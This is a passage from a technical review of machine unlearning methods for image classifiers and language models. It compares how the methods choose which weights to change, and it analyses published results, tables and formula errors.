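Liu and colleagues count it as a strength that Forsaken's forgetting rate is often higher than that of full retraining. But if the aim is to match the retrained model, exceeding its rate is an error. When the forget set was ordinary film reviews, the attack identified 151 of the 200 reviews as training data before unlearning. After retraining, it still identified 23 of those 151, presumably because they were easy to classify from what the network had learned from other data. After Forsaken, it identified only nine. Liu and colleagues similarly say that Forsaken removes general as well as specific memory of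 the forgotten data, and that this loses a little more accuracy.

The test also favours Forsaken because the loop pushes the model's outputs towards those for unseen data, and the attack relies on those same outputs. When Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement with an attack that could access the model's internals, the forgetting rates changed by less than 1.5 points.

A separate experiment is less open to this objection. Liu and colleagues planted 100 artificial sequences in the training text of a small language model, then used Forsaken to remove them. They tracked "exposure", which measures how easily an attacker could extract a planted sequence and depends on the probability the model assigns to that sequence. Exposure fell as the forgetting rate rose.

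### Speed and accuracy

Forsaken is fast because its loop runs only on the forget set. On CIFAR-10 with the TinyImage pictures, it took 16 seconds, compared with 1,089 for retraining. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of pictures to forget, from 4 seconds for 50 to 25 seconds for 300. When Liu and colleagues trained a network on 90 categories of TinyImage itself, retraining took 2,011 seconds and Forsaken still took 16.

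They compared Forsaken there with an older approach that records the gradients contributed by the forget set during training and later subtracts them. Subtracting the gradients lowered the network's test accuracy by 47.05 points, while Forsaken's learned change lowered it by 3.12. This is good evidence for learning the change instead of calculating it from past gradients. But retraining without the removed pictures raised accuracy by 2.06 points, because those pictures had been hurting it, so Forsaken finished about five points below the retrained network.

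Forsaken's advantage over splitting the data into shards depends on the number of shards. In a test on CIFAR-10 with mislabelled pictures from another dataset, Forsaken lost 3.34 points. The sharding scheme lost 14.78 points with ten shards, the number used in the main comparison, but only 1.07 with two. Sharding saved little time in either case, because a request to forget 200 scattered examples affects every shard.

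Liu and colleagues tested the penalty by removing the TinyImage pictures from CIFAR-10 at different settings:

| Penalty | γ | Forgetting rate | Loss of test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97.72% | 8.54 |
| Equal for all weights | 0.1 | 97.72% | 4.96 |
| Equal for all weights | 1 | 87.75% | 3.50 |
| Weighted by ω | 10 | 98.29% | 3.34 |
| Weighted by ω | 100 | 78.97% | 1.13 |

With a coefficient of 10, the weighted penalty beat both equal penalties on forgetting and accuracy. Raising the coefficient to 100 preserved more accuracy but reduced forgetting. The coefficients for the two kinds of penalty aren't comparable. The CIFAR-10 network classified 99.99% of its training images correctly, so its gradients on retained images were probably tiny, which would explain why the weighted penalty needed such large coefficients.

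The results on the other two datasets in this test were less clear. On film reviews, the weighted penalty with a coefficient of 10 raised the forgetting rate to 98.46%, from 88.72% under the equal penalty with a coefficient of 1, but reduced accuracy by 0.34 points more. On Reuters stories, it raised the rate from 85.54% to 96.35% but reduced accuracy by nearly two points more. Each penalty was tested at only two settings, so these comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from the weighting rather than the choice of coefficient.

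Two tables also disagree about how much accuracy was lost on each dataset. In the penalty test, the losses at a coefficient of 10 are 3.34 points for CIFAR-10, 2.66 for film reviews and 4.61 for Reuters stories. A later table, which compares neural networks with simpler kinds of model, gives the same three losses, in the same order, for film reviews, Reuters stories and newsgroup posts. The forgetting rates stay with the right datasets, so the accuracy figures may have shifted by one row. It isn't clear which table is correct, but all three losses are below five points in both.

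*ESC Erasing Space Concept for Knowledge Deletion* (2025) presents a more recent method for image models. The basic version deactivates the part of the model's feature space associated with the forget set, without any training. An enhanced version, like Forsaken, learns a mask, using a short optimisation to better balance what the model forgets and what it keeps.

### Damage beyond the forget set

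Test accuracy falls only when the model's top answer becomes wrong, so Liu and colleagues also looked for changes in the probabilities behind those answers. They took the retained training examples that the membership attack had identified as training data before unlearning, and measured the share it no longer identified afterwards. This share was 14.87% on CIFAR-10 with TinyImage pictures. On other tasks it ranged from 2.92% for film reviews to 19.92% for newsgroup posts.

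A retained image that looks less like training data may still get the right label, so these figures don't directly measure lost utility. They do show that removing 200 pictures changed the model's behaviour on many images that were meant to be retained. Liu and colleagues observed that tasks with more of this unwanted forgetting also tended to lose more accuracy.

Forsaken usually reached its best result after a few tens of rounds. Further rounds barely changed the forgetting rate but continued to reduce accuracy. Deciding when to stop therefore requires labelled data from the original task, because this loss of accuracy can't be detected from the model's outputs on the forget set.

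Forsaken also only partly repaired a model trained on mislabelled data. Liu and colleagues mislabelled some CIFAR-10 images of one class as another before training, then set the target outputs to those for correctly labelled data. Forsaken improved the network's recall on the affected class (the share of that class it correctly identified) but not its overall accuracy.

All of these measurements test accuracy on the task the network was trained for. That is reasonable for a classifier that only sorts pictures into ten classes, but a general-purpose model has many other abilities that such a test would miss. A penalty based on a small sample from one task also doesn't protect abilities that the sample doesn't exercise. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that knowledge inside AI models is so entangled that the side effects of unlearning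 are hard to predict, and that thorough testing is therefore necessary.

Forsaken also comes with no proof that the forgotten data is gone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not guarantee that it removes the data's "indirect footprint", the traces the data may have left in the model by influencing the rest of training.

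## What other rules choose the parameters in image models?

Other rules for image models change how weights are scored, which data the scores come from, or what happens to the chosen weights. *DeepClean* (Shi, Ghalyan and colleagues, 2023), an early related method, used the diagonal Fisher information to find privacy-sensitive weights and reset them.

### Scoring without labels

Selective synaptic dampening needs labelled images to compute its scores. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup removed that requirement in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*. Their example is a company that wants a catalogue of copyrighted pictures removed from a model, but has no training labels for the pictures and doesn't know whether the model was trained on them.

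Their rule is selective synaptic dampening with a different score, which measures how much the model's output changes when a weight moves. For small changes δ,

f(x; θ + δ) − f(x; θ) ≈ sum over i of (∂f/∂θ_i) × δ_i

A classifier has one output for each class, and computing a separate gradient for each would be slow. The score therefore uses the squared length of the output, which is the sum of the squared outputs:

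Ω_i = average of |∂(squared length of f(x; θ))/∂θ_i|

As with the original rule, the model's owner computes the full-data scores only once, so each unlearning request needs only the unlabelled forget images. The formula doesn't normalise scores by layer. The selection step hardly needs this normalisation, because it compares each weight's forget score with the same weight's full-data score.

Scoring weights by their effect on the length of the output vector can miss a weight that affects the answer. Suppose a network's outputs for two classes are 3 and 4, and raising a weight increases the first at a rate of 4 and decreases the second at a rate of 3. The squared length changes at a rate of 2 × (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) = 0, so the weight gets a score of zero on this image, although raising it far enough would change the answer.

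The new score also changes the effect of the selection threshold α, because Fisher scores square the gradients and Ω doesn't. If a weight's gradients are four times as large on the forget set as on the full data, its Fisher ratio is about 16 and its loss-free ratio is about 4, so with α = 10 only the original rule would select it. The usable range of α should therefore end at a lower value under the loss-free rule, and it did when the researchers removed rockets from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100. With α between 5 and 25, the edited network recognised no rockets and its retain accuracy was 74.7% to 76.1%, compared with 76.27% before the edit. At α = 50 it still recognised 71.88% of the rockets, whereas the original rule worked up to about 80. At α = 1, retain accuracy fell to 16.87%.

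On four CIFAR-100 classes (lamp, mushroom, rocket and sea), ResNet18's retain accuracy was 0.3 to 1.9 points higher with the loss-free score than with the original, and both rules removed each class completely. The Vision Transformer still recognised 36.89% of lamps after the original rule and none after the loss-free one. The original did slightly better on faces, with a retain accuracy of 98.42% compared with 98.15% for the loss-free rule. These results show that labels weren't essential, but they don't isolate the effect of the score, because the researchers took the original rule's settings from the earlier paper and searched for new ones for the loss-free rule.

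### Restricting which weights can train

SalUn's mask, which determines which weights can change, comes from the gradient of the average loss on the forget set:

m_i = 1 if |∂L_forget/∂θ_i| ≥ γ, otherwise 0

Fan and colleagues usually set γ to the median, so half of the weights can change. They then give every forget image a random wrong label, such as "frog" for an aeroplane, and train on these images together with the correctly labelled retain set. SalUn therefore needs labels and retained data throughout.

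Unlike the Fisher score, SalUn's score averages the gradients before taking the absolute value, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. SalUn can therefore freeze a weight that individual forget images depend on strongly, if their gradients for that weight have opposite signs.

Fan and colleagues tested the mask on ResNet18 by relabelling a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training images, with and without the mask. The average gap is the mean difference from the retrained network across the four measures. The attack result is the share of forget images that the attack classifies as unseen, the reverse of Foster and colleagues' measure.

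| Measure | Retrained | Relabelling without a mask | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget images misclassified | 5.24% | 7.61% | 2.85% |
| Retain accuracy | 100.00% | 99.67% | 99.62% |
| Test accuracy | 94.26% | 92.83% | 93.93% |
| Forget images labelled as unseen | 12.88% | 37.36% | 14.39% |
| Average gap (points) | 0 | 7.15 | 1.15 |

Almost all of the improvement is in the attack score. Without the mask, the model's confidence on the relabelled images fell below that of a network never trained on them. The mask prevented this, but retain accuracy was already nearly perfect without it.

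When the forget set was half of the training data, SalUn again reduced the average gap, from 6.65 to 2.65, but the mask also lowered retain accuracy from 99.55% to 94.28% and test accuracy from 91.31% to 89.29%. (These figures come from the paper's main results. In its separate comparison of methods with and without masks, the columns for half the data repeat the unmasked results for a tenth.) Adding the mask to ordinary fine-tuning on retained data reduced the average gap from 3.78 to 2.37 but lowered test accuracy from 94.06% to 89.89%, so the average gap can shrink even when the side effects grow.

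Fan and colleagues also tried a version with no fixed mask that penalises the total size of the changes, much like Forsaken's L1 penalty. Its average gap was 2.19 when unlearning a tenth of the data and 4.30 when unlearning half, both worse than with the fixed mask.

The share of frozen weights matters too. Freezing 90% stopped an image generator from forgetting aeroplanes, while freezing only 10% let it forget them but made its other pictures worse. In the same generator, a random mask produced noisy images and degraded other classes, although Fan and colleagues showed this only with sample pictures, not measurements. The best share of frozen weights was higher for larger forget sets.

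These were 2023 results, and later ones are less favourable to SalUn. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, ran both SalUn and unmasked relabelling on three datasets and three architectures. Across eleven comparisons, SalUn came closer to the retrained network in six and unmasked relabelling in five. On CIFAR-10 with a random tenth forgotten, the average gap on one network was 5.99 for SalUn and 2.70 for unmasked relabelling, but on another it was 2.36 for SalUn and 12.17 for unmasked relabelling. Shi and Wang used the same learning rate and number of training passes for both methods within each main setup, whereas Fan and colleagues had searched for good settings. The mask's benefit evidently depends on the network and on how carefully the method is tuned.

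### Building the mask from retained data

A weight with a large forget gradient may also matter for the retain set. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024) argued in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* that masks based only on the forget set therefore mishandle these shared weights.

The argument uses linear regression with more weights than training examples. Each weight belongs to one input feature. Some features appear only in the forget set, some only in the retain set, and some in both. The trained model already fits the retain set perfectly, so further training on retained data changes none of the weights and the model forgets nothing.

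Ding and colleagues then consider setting some weights to zero before this further training:

- If they delete only the weights for features unique to the forget set, the loss on the retain set stays at zero and the loss on the forget set is close to that of the retrained model.
- If they also delete the weights for shared features, the loss on the retain set generally rises above zero. Further training repairs it fully only if the retained examples used for training cover all the directions in which the retain set varies.

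Deleting shared weights can therefore reduce the model's utility while causing little forgetting. Ding and colleagues derive retention-based masking from this observation. It freezes the weights with large gradients on the retain set and trains the others the same way SalUn trains its selected weights.

The theorem only loosely supports this rule. It concerns weights set to zero, while SalUn lets shared weights change under a loss that includes the retain set. Also, a weight in a deep network doesn't belong to a single feature.

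Ding and colleagues compared the two masks on ResNet18 over five seeds:

| Task | Average gap, SalUn | Average gap, retention-based | Retain accuracy, SalUn | Retain accuracy, retention-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random images | 1.39 | 0.88 | 99.62% | 99.72% |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 0.50 | 0.42 | 99.47% | 99.69% |
| CIFAR-100, random images | 7.91 | 6.80 | 98.65% | 98.74% |

Retention-based masking came closer than SalUn to the retrained network each time. But its advantage in retain accuracy, which it was designed to protect, was at most 0.22 points, no larger than the standard deviation across seeds. Its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly lower than SalUn's in both tasks. On CIFAR-100, both methods lost more than five points of test accuracy relative to retraining when they removed random images.

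### Excluding weights before selecting them

Shi and Wang combine both kinds of score. Their mask excludes the parameters with the largest gradients on the retain set, usually the top 10%, and then keeps those in the top 50% for the forget set. It selects or excludes whole tensors, the blocks in which a network stores its weights, such as one attention matrix. Freezing a whole tensor avoids computing its gradients, whereas masking individual weights still requires computing all of them.

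A tensor's score is the length of its gradient vector divided by its number of weights. Shi and Wang intended the division to make tensors of different sizes comparable, but it gives smaller tensors higher scores when the weights have equal gradients. If every weight has a gradient of 1, a tensor of 100 weights scores 10/100 = 0.1 and a tensor of 10,000 weights scores 100/10,000 = 0.01. Small tensors are therefore more likely to be excluded as important to the retain set, and also more likely to pass the test for the forget set.

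The mask is one part of a longer procedure. It starts with the original weights θ_o and the weights θ_p produced by some other unlearning method. It then draws a curve between them:

θ(t) = (1 − t)² θ_o + 2t(1 − t) θ_c + t² θ_p

The control weights θ_c bend the curve, and training adjusts them to lower the loss on the retain set and raise it on the forget set. The mask determines which control weights are trainable. Finally, Shi and Wang estimate which point on the curve gives the best model, normally with t between 0.75 and 1.

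A tensor's weights can change even when this mask excludes it, because at t = 0.75, θ_p accounts for 56% of each final weight. If the first unlearning method damaged a weight that matters for performance on the retain set, the final model keeps much of that damage, even if the mask excludes the weight.

In an initial test on CIFAR-10, Shi and Wang compared their mask with a random one of the same size. Halfway along the curve, the random mask gave 3.44 points lower retain accuracy and 2.48 points lower test accuracy. Replacing their mask with SalUn's made less difference. The final average gap was 1.34 with SalUn's mask and 1.00 with theirs, and retain accuracy was 98.18% with SalUn's and 98.69% with theirs. The method that supplied θ_p had an average gap of 2.97, so most of the improvement came from the curve, with either mask. The clearest benefit of the tensor mask was speed, at 6.8 minutes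 compared with 9.3.

### Adding noise or starting again

All three masks above need retained data for training. FINU, a method from 2026, needs only the trained model and the forget set. It uses Fisher information to find the weights in each layer that most influence the forget set, then adds noise to them. An optimiser adjusts this noise to maximise the loss on the forget set.

Fisher Forgetting, an earlier method by Golatkar and colleagues, also adds noise, but adds the least to weights that matter for the retain set. FINU directs its noise at weights that matter for the forget set, and doesn't reduce it when those weights also matter for the retain set.

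FINU's objective can also make the model forget more than the retrained reference, which may still recognise many of the forgotten images, so the method has to limit the noise.

*Attack and Reset for Unlearning* makes a more drastic change by giving new starting values to half of a network's convolutional filters, small groups of weights that each detect one local pattern. For each forget image, the method creates adversarial noise, a faint pattern that increases the model's error. It then compares each filter's gradient on the image with its gradient on the noise. A small difference suggests that the filter responds to the same features in both, so the method resets the filters with the smallest differences. The network then needs further training on the retain set to restore whatever else those filters did.

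### The rules side by side

| Rule | Score | Data needed | Change to the chosen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-free dampening | Change in the output's squared length, on the forget set relative to the full data | Unlabelled forget set, plus full-data scores computed once | Shrinks them |
| SalUn | Large loss gradient on the forget set | Labelled forget and retain sets | Trains them on wrong labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set |
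| Retention-based masking | Small loss gradient on the retain set | Labelled forget and retain sets | Trains them as SalUn does |
| Two-stage mask | Large forget gradient, after excluding large retain gradients | Labelled forget set, part of the retain set, a small validation set and an already unlearned model | Trains the control weights of a curve |
| FINU | High Fisher information on the forget set, within each layer | Forget set only | Adds learned noise |
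| Attack and reset | Small difference between a filter's gradients on an image and on its adversarial noise | Labelled forget set, plus the retain set for repair | Gives them new starting values |

The next table applies five of the rules to six made-up weights. The forget set is 1% of the data. For simplicity, each weight has the same gradient on every example in a set, and the loss and the squared output length have gradients of the same size. Both dampening rules use α = 10. SalUn and retention-based masking each train half of the weights. The two-stage rule, applied here to single weights, excludes the weight with the largest gradient on the retain set and keeps those whose gradients on the forget set are in the top half.

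| Weight | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Original dampening | Loss-free dampening | SalUn | Retention-based | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | shrinks | shrinks | trains | trains | trains |
| B | 30 | 25 | – | – | trains | – | – |
| C | 4 | 1 | shrinks | – | – | trains | – |
| D | 12 | 8 | – | – | trains | – | trains |
| E | 1 | 0.5 | – | – | – | trains | – |
| F | 2 | 15 | – | – | – | – | – |

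Weight A is the only one that all the rules choose. SalUn also trains B, which matters more to the retain set than any other weight in the table. Retention-based masking leaves B unchanged but trains E, which hardly matters to the forget set or the retain set.

In a real network, forget and retain gradients don't vary as freely as in this table. If training has reached an exact minimum, the average gradient over all the data is zero. With a fraction p of the data in the forget set, this means

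p × (average forget gradient) + (1 − p) × (average retain gradient) = 0

so each weight's average retain gradient is −p/(1 − p) times its average forget gradient. Ranking weights by the size of either average then gives the same order. SalUn would train the top half of that order and retention-based masking the bottom half, so they would choose opposite weights. Real training stops short of an exact minimum and often adds a penalty on large weights, so the actual masks may overlap. Still, an average retain gradient is a poor measure of what the retain set needs, because training has already pushed it towards zero. Fisher scores and Ω avoid this problem because squares and absolute values can't cancel.

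### What each rule leaves unprotected

Rules that compare the forget set with the full data can still remove weights that several classes share, because averaging over the full data understates how much those classes depend on them. CIFAR-100 has five classes of people: baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Suppose a weight matters equally to all five and not at all to the other 95. Its score for babies is then 20 times its full-data score. With α = 10 and λ = 1, forgetting babies would shrink the weight by 95%, reducing its contribution to the other four classes as well.

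Loss-free dampening did more harm when it removed babies from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-20 than when it removed lamps. Retain accuracy fell from 82.45% to 78.93% for babies, but only from 82.61% to 81.54% for lamps. Shared weights may be the reason, though the experiment didn't test this.

SalUn, FINU and the attack-and-reset method choose weights without using the retain set, so they can all select a weight like B. SalUn and attack-and-reset rely on training with the retain set to limit the damage. FINU relies on controlling the noise and on the forget set's influence being concentrated in weights that other images don't need.

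Retained data protects only what it contains. Shi and Wang tested a version of their method that sets the strength of forgetting automatically, and found that retain accuracy dropped significantly when the search used only 10% or 20% of the retain set. They recommend using at least 30%. That is easier for CIFAR-10 than for a large image generator, whose training data may be unavailable or too large to use.

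When Fan and colleagues removed nudity from such a generator, their retain set was 800 images that the model had produced from the prompt "a photo of a person wearing clothes". Training on those images directly protected the model's ability to draw clothed people. Its ability to draw landscapes or animals was protected only indirectly, because the mask froze half of the weights and the training run was short.

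Labels impose a similar limit on classifiers. A network trained to estimate age from faces may also have learned features useful for other tasks, but the retained age labels don't directly protect those features. Loss-free dampening doesn't need labels, but it still measures importance through the same final outputs. If a feature has no effect on those outputs, the weights that produce it score zero on both the full data and the forget set, so the rule doesn't change them. If the feature has a slight effect on the forget images and almost none elsewhere, the rule treats its weights as specialised to the forget set and shrinks them.

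## How are these methods used in language models, and what else do the models lose?

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). People then use it to translate, write code, answer medical questions and do many other tasks. The retain set is usually a few thousand questions and answers or a sample of ordinary text, so it covers only a tiny part of what the model can do.

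The forget set can also be hard to identify, since hazardous knowledge, for example, may be scattered across thousands of documents. Many experiments use TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, generated by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune an existing model (train it further) on the whole set, then try to remove the information about some of the authors. Because the original model was never trained on these authors, researchers can make a retrained reference with little compute by fine-tuning the original model again without the forget set.

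### Related facts share weights

A model can become less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris because it has lost the fact itself, the meaning of "capital", or the habit of following "is" with an answer. Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025), in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, found that unlearning this fact also unlearned "The capital of Italy is Rome" about 75% as strongly. They suspect that the model mostly lost its understanding of the English word "capital" in that context.

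Their report links to code but does not name the model or the measure behind the 75%. Sondej and Yang (2025) give both for a similar test in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They compared the weight updates that would unlearn different facts in Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

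The update for France had a similarity of 0.84 with the update for Spain and Madrid, but 0.08 with the update for the fact that diamond contains carbon. If two facts have gradients of equal length and a similarity of 0.84, a small edit that unlearns the first affects the second 84% as much. The edited model might still answer "Madrid", so the similarity isn't an error rate. The earlier 75% may come from the same kind of measurement, but neither publication confirms this.

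The similarity with the Portuguese statement of France's capital was only 0.04. Unlearning France's capital in English would therefore damage the model's knowledge of Spain's capital in English more than its knowledge of France's capital in Portuguese.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether this kind of sharing causes side effects. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia. They varied how much of each model's training used a technique that steers biology into a small reserved group of weights. They then unlearned biology from all six models with three methods, none of which uses a mask.

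With two of the methods, the models that separated biology best had about a quarter as much retain-set damage as the ordinary model at the same level of forgetting. With the third, the ordinary model had only 1.3 times as much damage as those models, and the error ranges overlapped. The technique may have changed other properties of the models, but the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same, so this is good evidence that shared structure makes side effects worse. Someone editing a finished model has to work with whatever separation its training produced.

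### Rescaling an edit weight by weight

Task arithmetic edits a model by adding or subtracting differences between sets of weights. To remove a forget set, someone fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set alone and records how far each weight moves. This list of changes is the task vector, V. Subtracting V from the model that learned everything should take out what the forget set contributed:

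new weights = θ_full − V

In practice this also removes much of what the model learned from the retain set. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, therefore multiply each entry of V by a number between 0 and 1:

new θ_i = θ_i − w_i × V_i, where w_i = |f_i| / (|f_i| + |r_i|)

Here f_i and r_i are the weight's gradients on the forget set and the retain set. A second version, which the paper calls the Fisher version, uses f_i² and r_i² instead.

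If a weight is 0.80 and its entry in V is 0.04, plain subtraction reduces it to 0.76. When the weight's forget gradient is three times its retain gradient, the first version applies 75% of the edit, giving 0.770, and the Fisher version applies 90%, giving 0.764. When the retain gradient is three times the forget gradient, the first version applies 25%, giving 0.790, and the Fisher version applies 10%, giving 0.796. Unlike selective synaptic dampening, neither version has a threshold, so nearly every weight moves a little.

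The Fisher version, as written, squares the average gradient, so positive and negative gradients can cancel. A weight with large gradients of opposite sign on different retained examples could therefore be scored as unimportant and receive most of the edit.

Cai and colleagues tested both versions on TOFU with Llama-3.2 models of about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table gives averages over requests to forget 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. Extraction strength is the largest share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the beginning. A model that needs the first quarter scores 0.75.

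| Model | Utility, 1B | Retain-set extraction, 1B | Utility, 3B | Retain-set extraction, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.599 | 0.737 | 0.666 | 0.884 |
| Retrained reference | 0.596 | 0.748 | 0.657 | 0.887 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.495 | 0.207 | 0.612 | 0.304 |
| Rescaled by gradients | 0.556 | 0.376 | 0.664 | 0.563 |
| Rescaled by Fisher version | 0.562 | 0.414 | 0.665 | 0.613 |

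On the larger model, the rescaled edits match the retrained reference on utility, but extraction from the retain set is about a third lower. The utility score combines results on the retained fictional authors, real authors and general world facts. The model knew about the last two before it saw TOFU, so good results on them can offset losses on the fictional authors.

Forgetting more data did more damage. With gradient rescaling on the smaller model, extraction from the retain set was 0.551 after forgetting 1% of the data and 0.266 after forgetting 10%.

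Cai and colleagues also tried halving the whole edit, with w_i = 0.5 for every weight. For the 10% request on the smaller model, this gave a utility of 0.548 and a retain-set extraction of 0.309, both slightly better than the 0.542 and 0.266 from gradient rescaling. Gradient rescaling gave better forgetting, scoring −1.1 against −2.8 for the halved edit on a statistical comparison with the retrained reference, where zero is a perfect match. Much of the protection for utility therefore came from making a smaller edit, although the results were sensitive to the constant, which is hard to choose.

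On a benchmark of BBC news articles, plain subtraction cut the score for retained knowledge from 0.555 to 0.023. Rescaling kept it at 0.416 with gradients and 0.464 with the Fisher version, both well below the reference's 0.560. The rescaled models sometimes replaced a forgotten fact with a false one. When asked to name a tour guide in one of the forgotten articles, they gave the wrong name. Cai and colleagues count this as a success because a model that never saw the article might also make up an answer.

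### Updating selected neurons

Each layer of these language models has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many researchers believe stores much of the model's factual knowledge. *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) looks for the MLP neurons that contribute most to the forget set and leaves the other MLP neurons unchanged.

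Their score measures what happens as a neuron goes from silent to its usual activity. If β is the neuron's usual activation on an example, the method sets the activation to m evenly spaced values from β/m up to β and computes the gradient of the loss at each:

score = sum over examples of β × (average over the m steps of ∂loss/∂activation)

For each example, this approximates how much the loss changes when the neuron is switched off from its usual activation. That is an advantage over the Fisher score, which describes only small changes, but it still measures the effect of one neuron at a time.

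The published formula appears to have the wrong sign. A neuron that helps the model produce the forget-set answer lowers the loss, so the formula gives it a negative score. The method selects neurons whose score exceeds a fraction t of the highest score in their layer, which would favour neurons that make the answer less likely. Reversing the sign would correct this.

The second step trains the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set. It uses Sophia, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss. Only the selected neurons' weights and the attention layers can change. The mask doesn't protect the attention layers, so only the retain-set term in the loss limits the damage there.

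Agarwal and colleagues compared this with the same training without the neuron mask. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right answer on TOFU.

| Model | Forget set, no mask | Forget set, SIMU | Retain set, no mask | Retain set, SIMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.25% | 20.00% | 72.25% | 78.00% |
| OLMo-1B | 22.75% | 10.25% | 78.00% | 75.50% |

Before unlearning, the two models answered 85.75% and 78.75% of the retain questions correctly. On Llama-2-7B, the mask preserved more retained knowledge but removed less of the forget set. On OLMo-1B, it removed more of the forget set but also more of the retained knowledge. Measured by exact answers alone, the mask improved either forgetting or retention on each model, but not both.

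Other results favour SIMU more clearly. By a looser measure, which counts overlapping text, Llama forgot almost the same amount with and without the mask, while the mask raised its retain score from 0.596 to 0.669. On LUME, a benchmark of creative writing, fake personal details and real documents, the masked Llama model forgot more and retained more. The gains on OLMo were smaller. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to Llama's forget-set knowledge being concentrated in fewer neurons. Anyone relying on the method for a new model would first have to measure that concentration.

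### Learning the mask during training

Deletion requests usually arrive one after another, and each can damage knowledge that a later request will target. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a model that had unlearned some TOFU authors was already less likely to answer questions correctly about authors it had not yet been asked to forget. Unlearning the later authors at full strength then removed too much.

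Their method, ALKN, also fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change. During the fine-tuning, a mask decides which weights can move. Each weight has a running score m_i, and the weight can move only if its score is above a threshold. The threshold rises as training continues, so fewer weights move in the later steps. The published update is

m_i ← m_i + λ × u_i × r_i − μ × M_i

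where u_i is the gradient on the forget set, r_i is the gradient on the retain set, and M_i is 1 if an earlier request made a large change to the weight. The coefficient λ scales the subtraction, and μ controls how strongly the mask avoids weights that earlier requests have used.

The plus sign before λ looks wrong. If the gradients u_i and r_i are both positive, fine-tuning on the forget set lowers the weight in the copy. Subtracting that change raises the weight in the final model, which also raises the loss on the retain set because r_i is positive. The score should therefore fall when the two gradients have the same sign, but the published rule makes it rise. A minus sign would fix this, unless the code defines one of the gradients with the opposite sign.

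Two other parts of ALKN weaken the edit. Weights that earlier requests changed get a lower learning rate, and text the model has already partly forgotten counts for less in the loss. Each token's loss is multiplied by σ(s × (p − 1)), where p is the probability the model gave the correct token, σ is the logistic function and s is a setting. With s = 4, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a factor of 0.40, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.03.

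Wuerkaixi and colleagues applied five unlearning requests in a row to Phi-1.5, a small language model. Each request covered four TOFU authors, and the table shows the results after the fifth. The researchers treat a text overlap of about 0.35 with the forgotten answers as sufficient forgetting.

| Method | Overlap with forgotten answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.985 | 0.524 |
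| Plain task vector | 0.303 | 0.296 |
| WAGLE | 0.373 | 0.301 |
| ALKN | 0.331 | 0.453 |
| ALKN without the mask | 0.307 | 0.389 |
| ALKN without the reduced token weights | 0.234 | 0.335 |

ALKN kept far more utility than the alternatives at a similar level of forgetting, partly because of the mask. Removing the token weighting reduced utility even more than removing the mask did, though some of that difference arose because the version without weighting also forgot more than necessary. According to the paper's introduction, ALKN retained over 95% of the original utility, but its score of 0.453 is only 86% of the original 0.524.

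WAGLE, one of the methods compared in this test, selects weights by their importance to both forgetting and retaining. Three other methods from 2025 vary the scoring. GRAIL uses gradients from several domains at once to separate what the model should lose from what it should keep. SUV, designed for copyrighted books, uses Fisher information to penalize changes that would hurt other tasks. MMUnlearner adapts a SalUn-style mask to models that process images and text. It protects weights that matter for the written facts about a person while the model forgets what that person looks like.

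### Allowing updates only where signs agree

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, ask which direction each weight should move, where most importance scores ask only how much it matters. Their rule, disruption masking, uses two gradients. The unlearning gradient g_u belongs to the loss that the optimiser minimises in order to forget, and the retain gradient g_r belongs to the ordinary loss on the retain set. The rule is

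update with g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, otherwise leave the weight unchanged

When the signs agree, the step that helps the model forget should also slightly improve its performance on the retain set.

In the made-up example below, the unlearning loss is the negative of the forget-set loss, so its gradient, g_u, is the negative of the forget-set gradient. Each permitted step changes a weight by −0.01 × g_u. The last two columns show the estimated effect each step would have if the rule allowed it.

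| Weight | g_u | g_r | Allowed? | Step | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −1 | Yes | +0.03 | +0.09 | −0.030 |
| B | 2 | −2 | No | −0.02 | +0.04 | +0.040 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.005 |
| D | −4 | 0.1 | No | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.004 |

Without the mask, all four weights move, the forget loss rises by 0.30 and the retain loss rises by 0.009. With the mask, only A and C move, the forget loss rises by just 0.10 and the retain loss falls by 0.035. Moving D would raise the forget loss the most and barely raise the retain loss, but the rule blocks it because it uses only the signs of the gradients, not their sizes.

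Sondej and colleagues found that the signs agree for about half of the weights. They used a running average of retain gradients, since a single batch may be unrepresentative. They also tried scoring weights by the absolute size of their retain gradients, which is closer to a Fisher score, but this worked less well. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a change that would help the retain set is counted as harmful.

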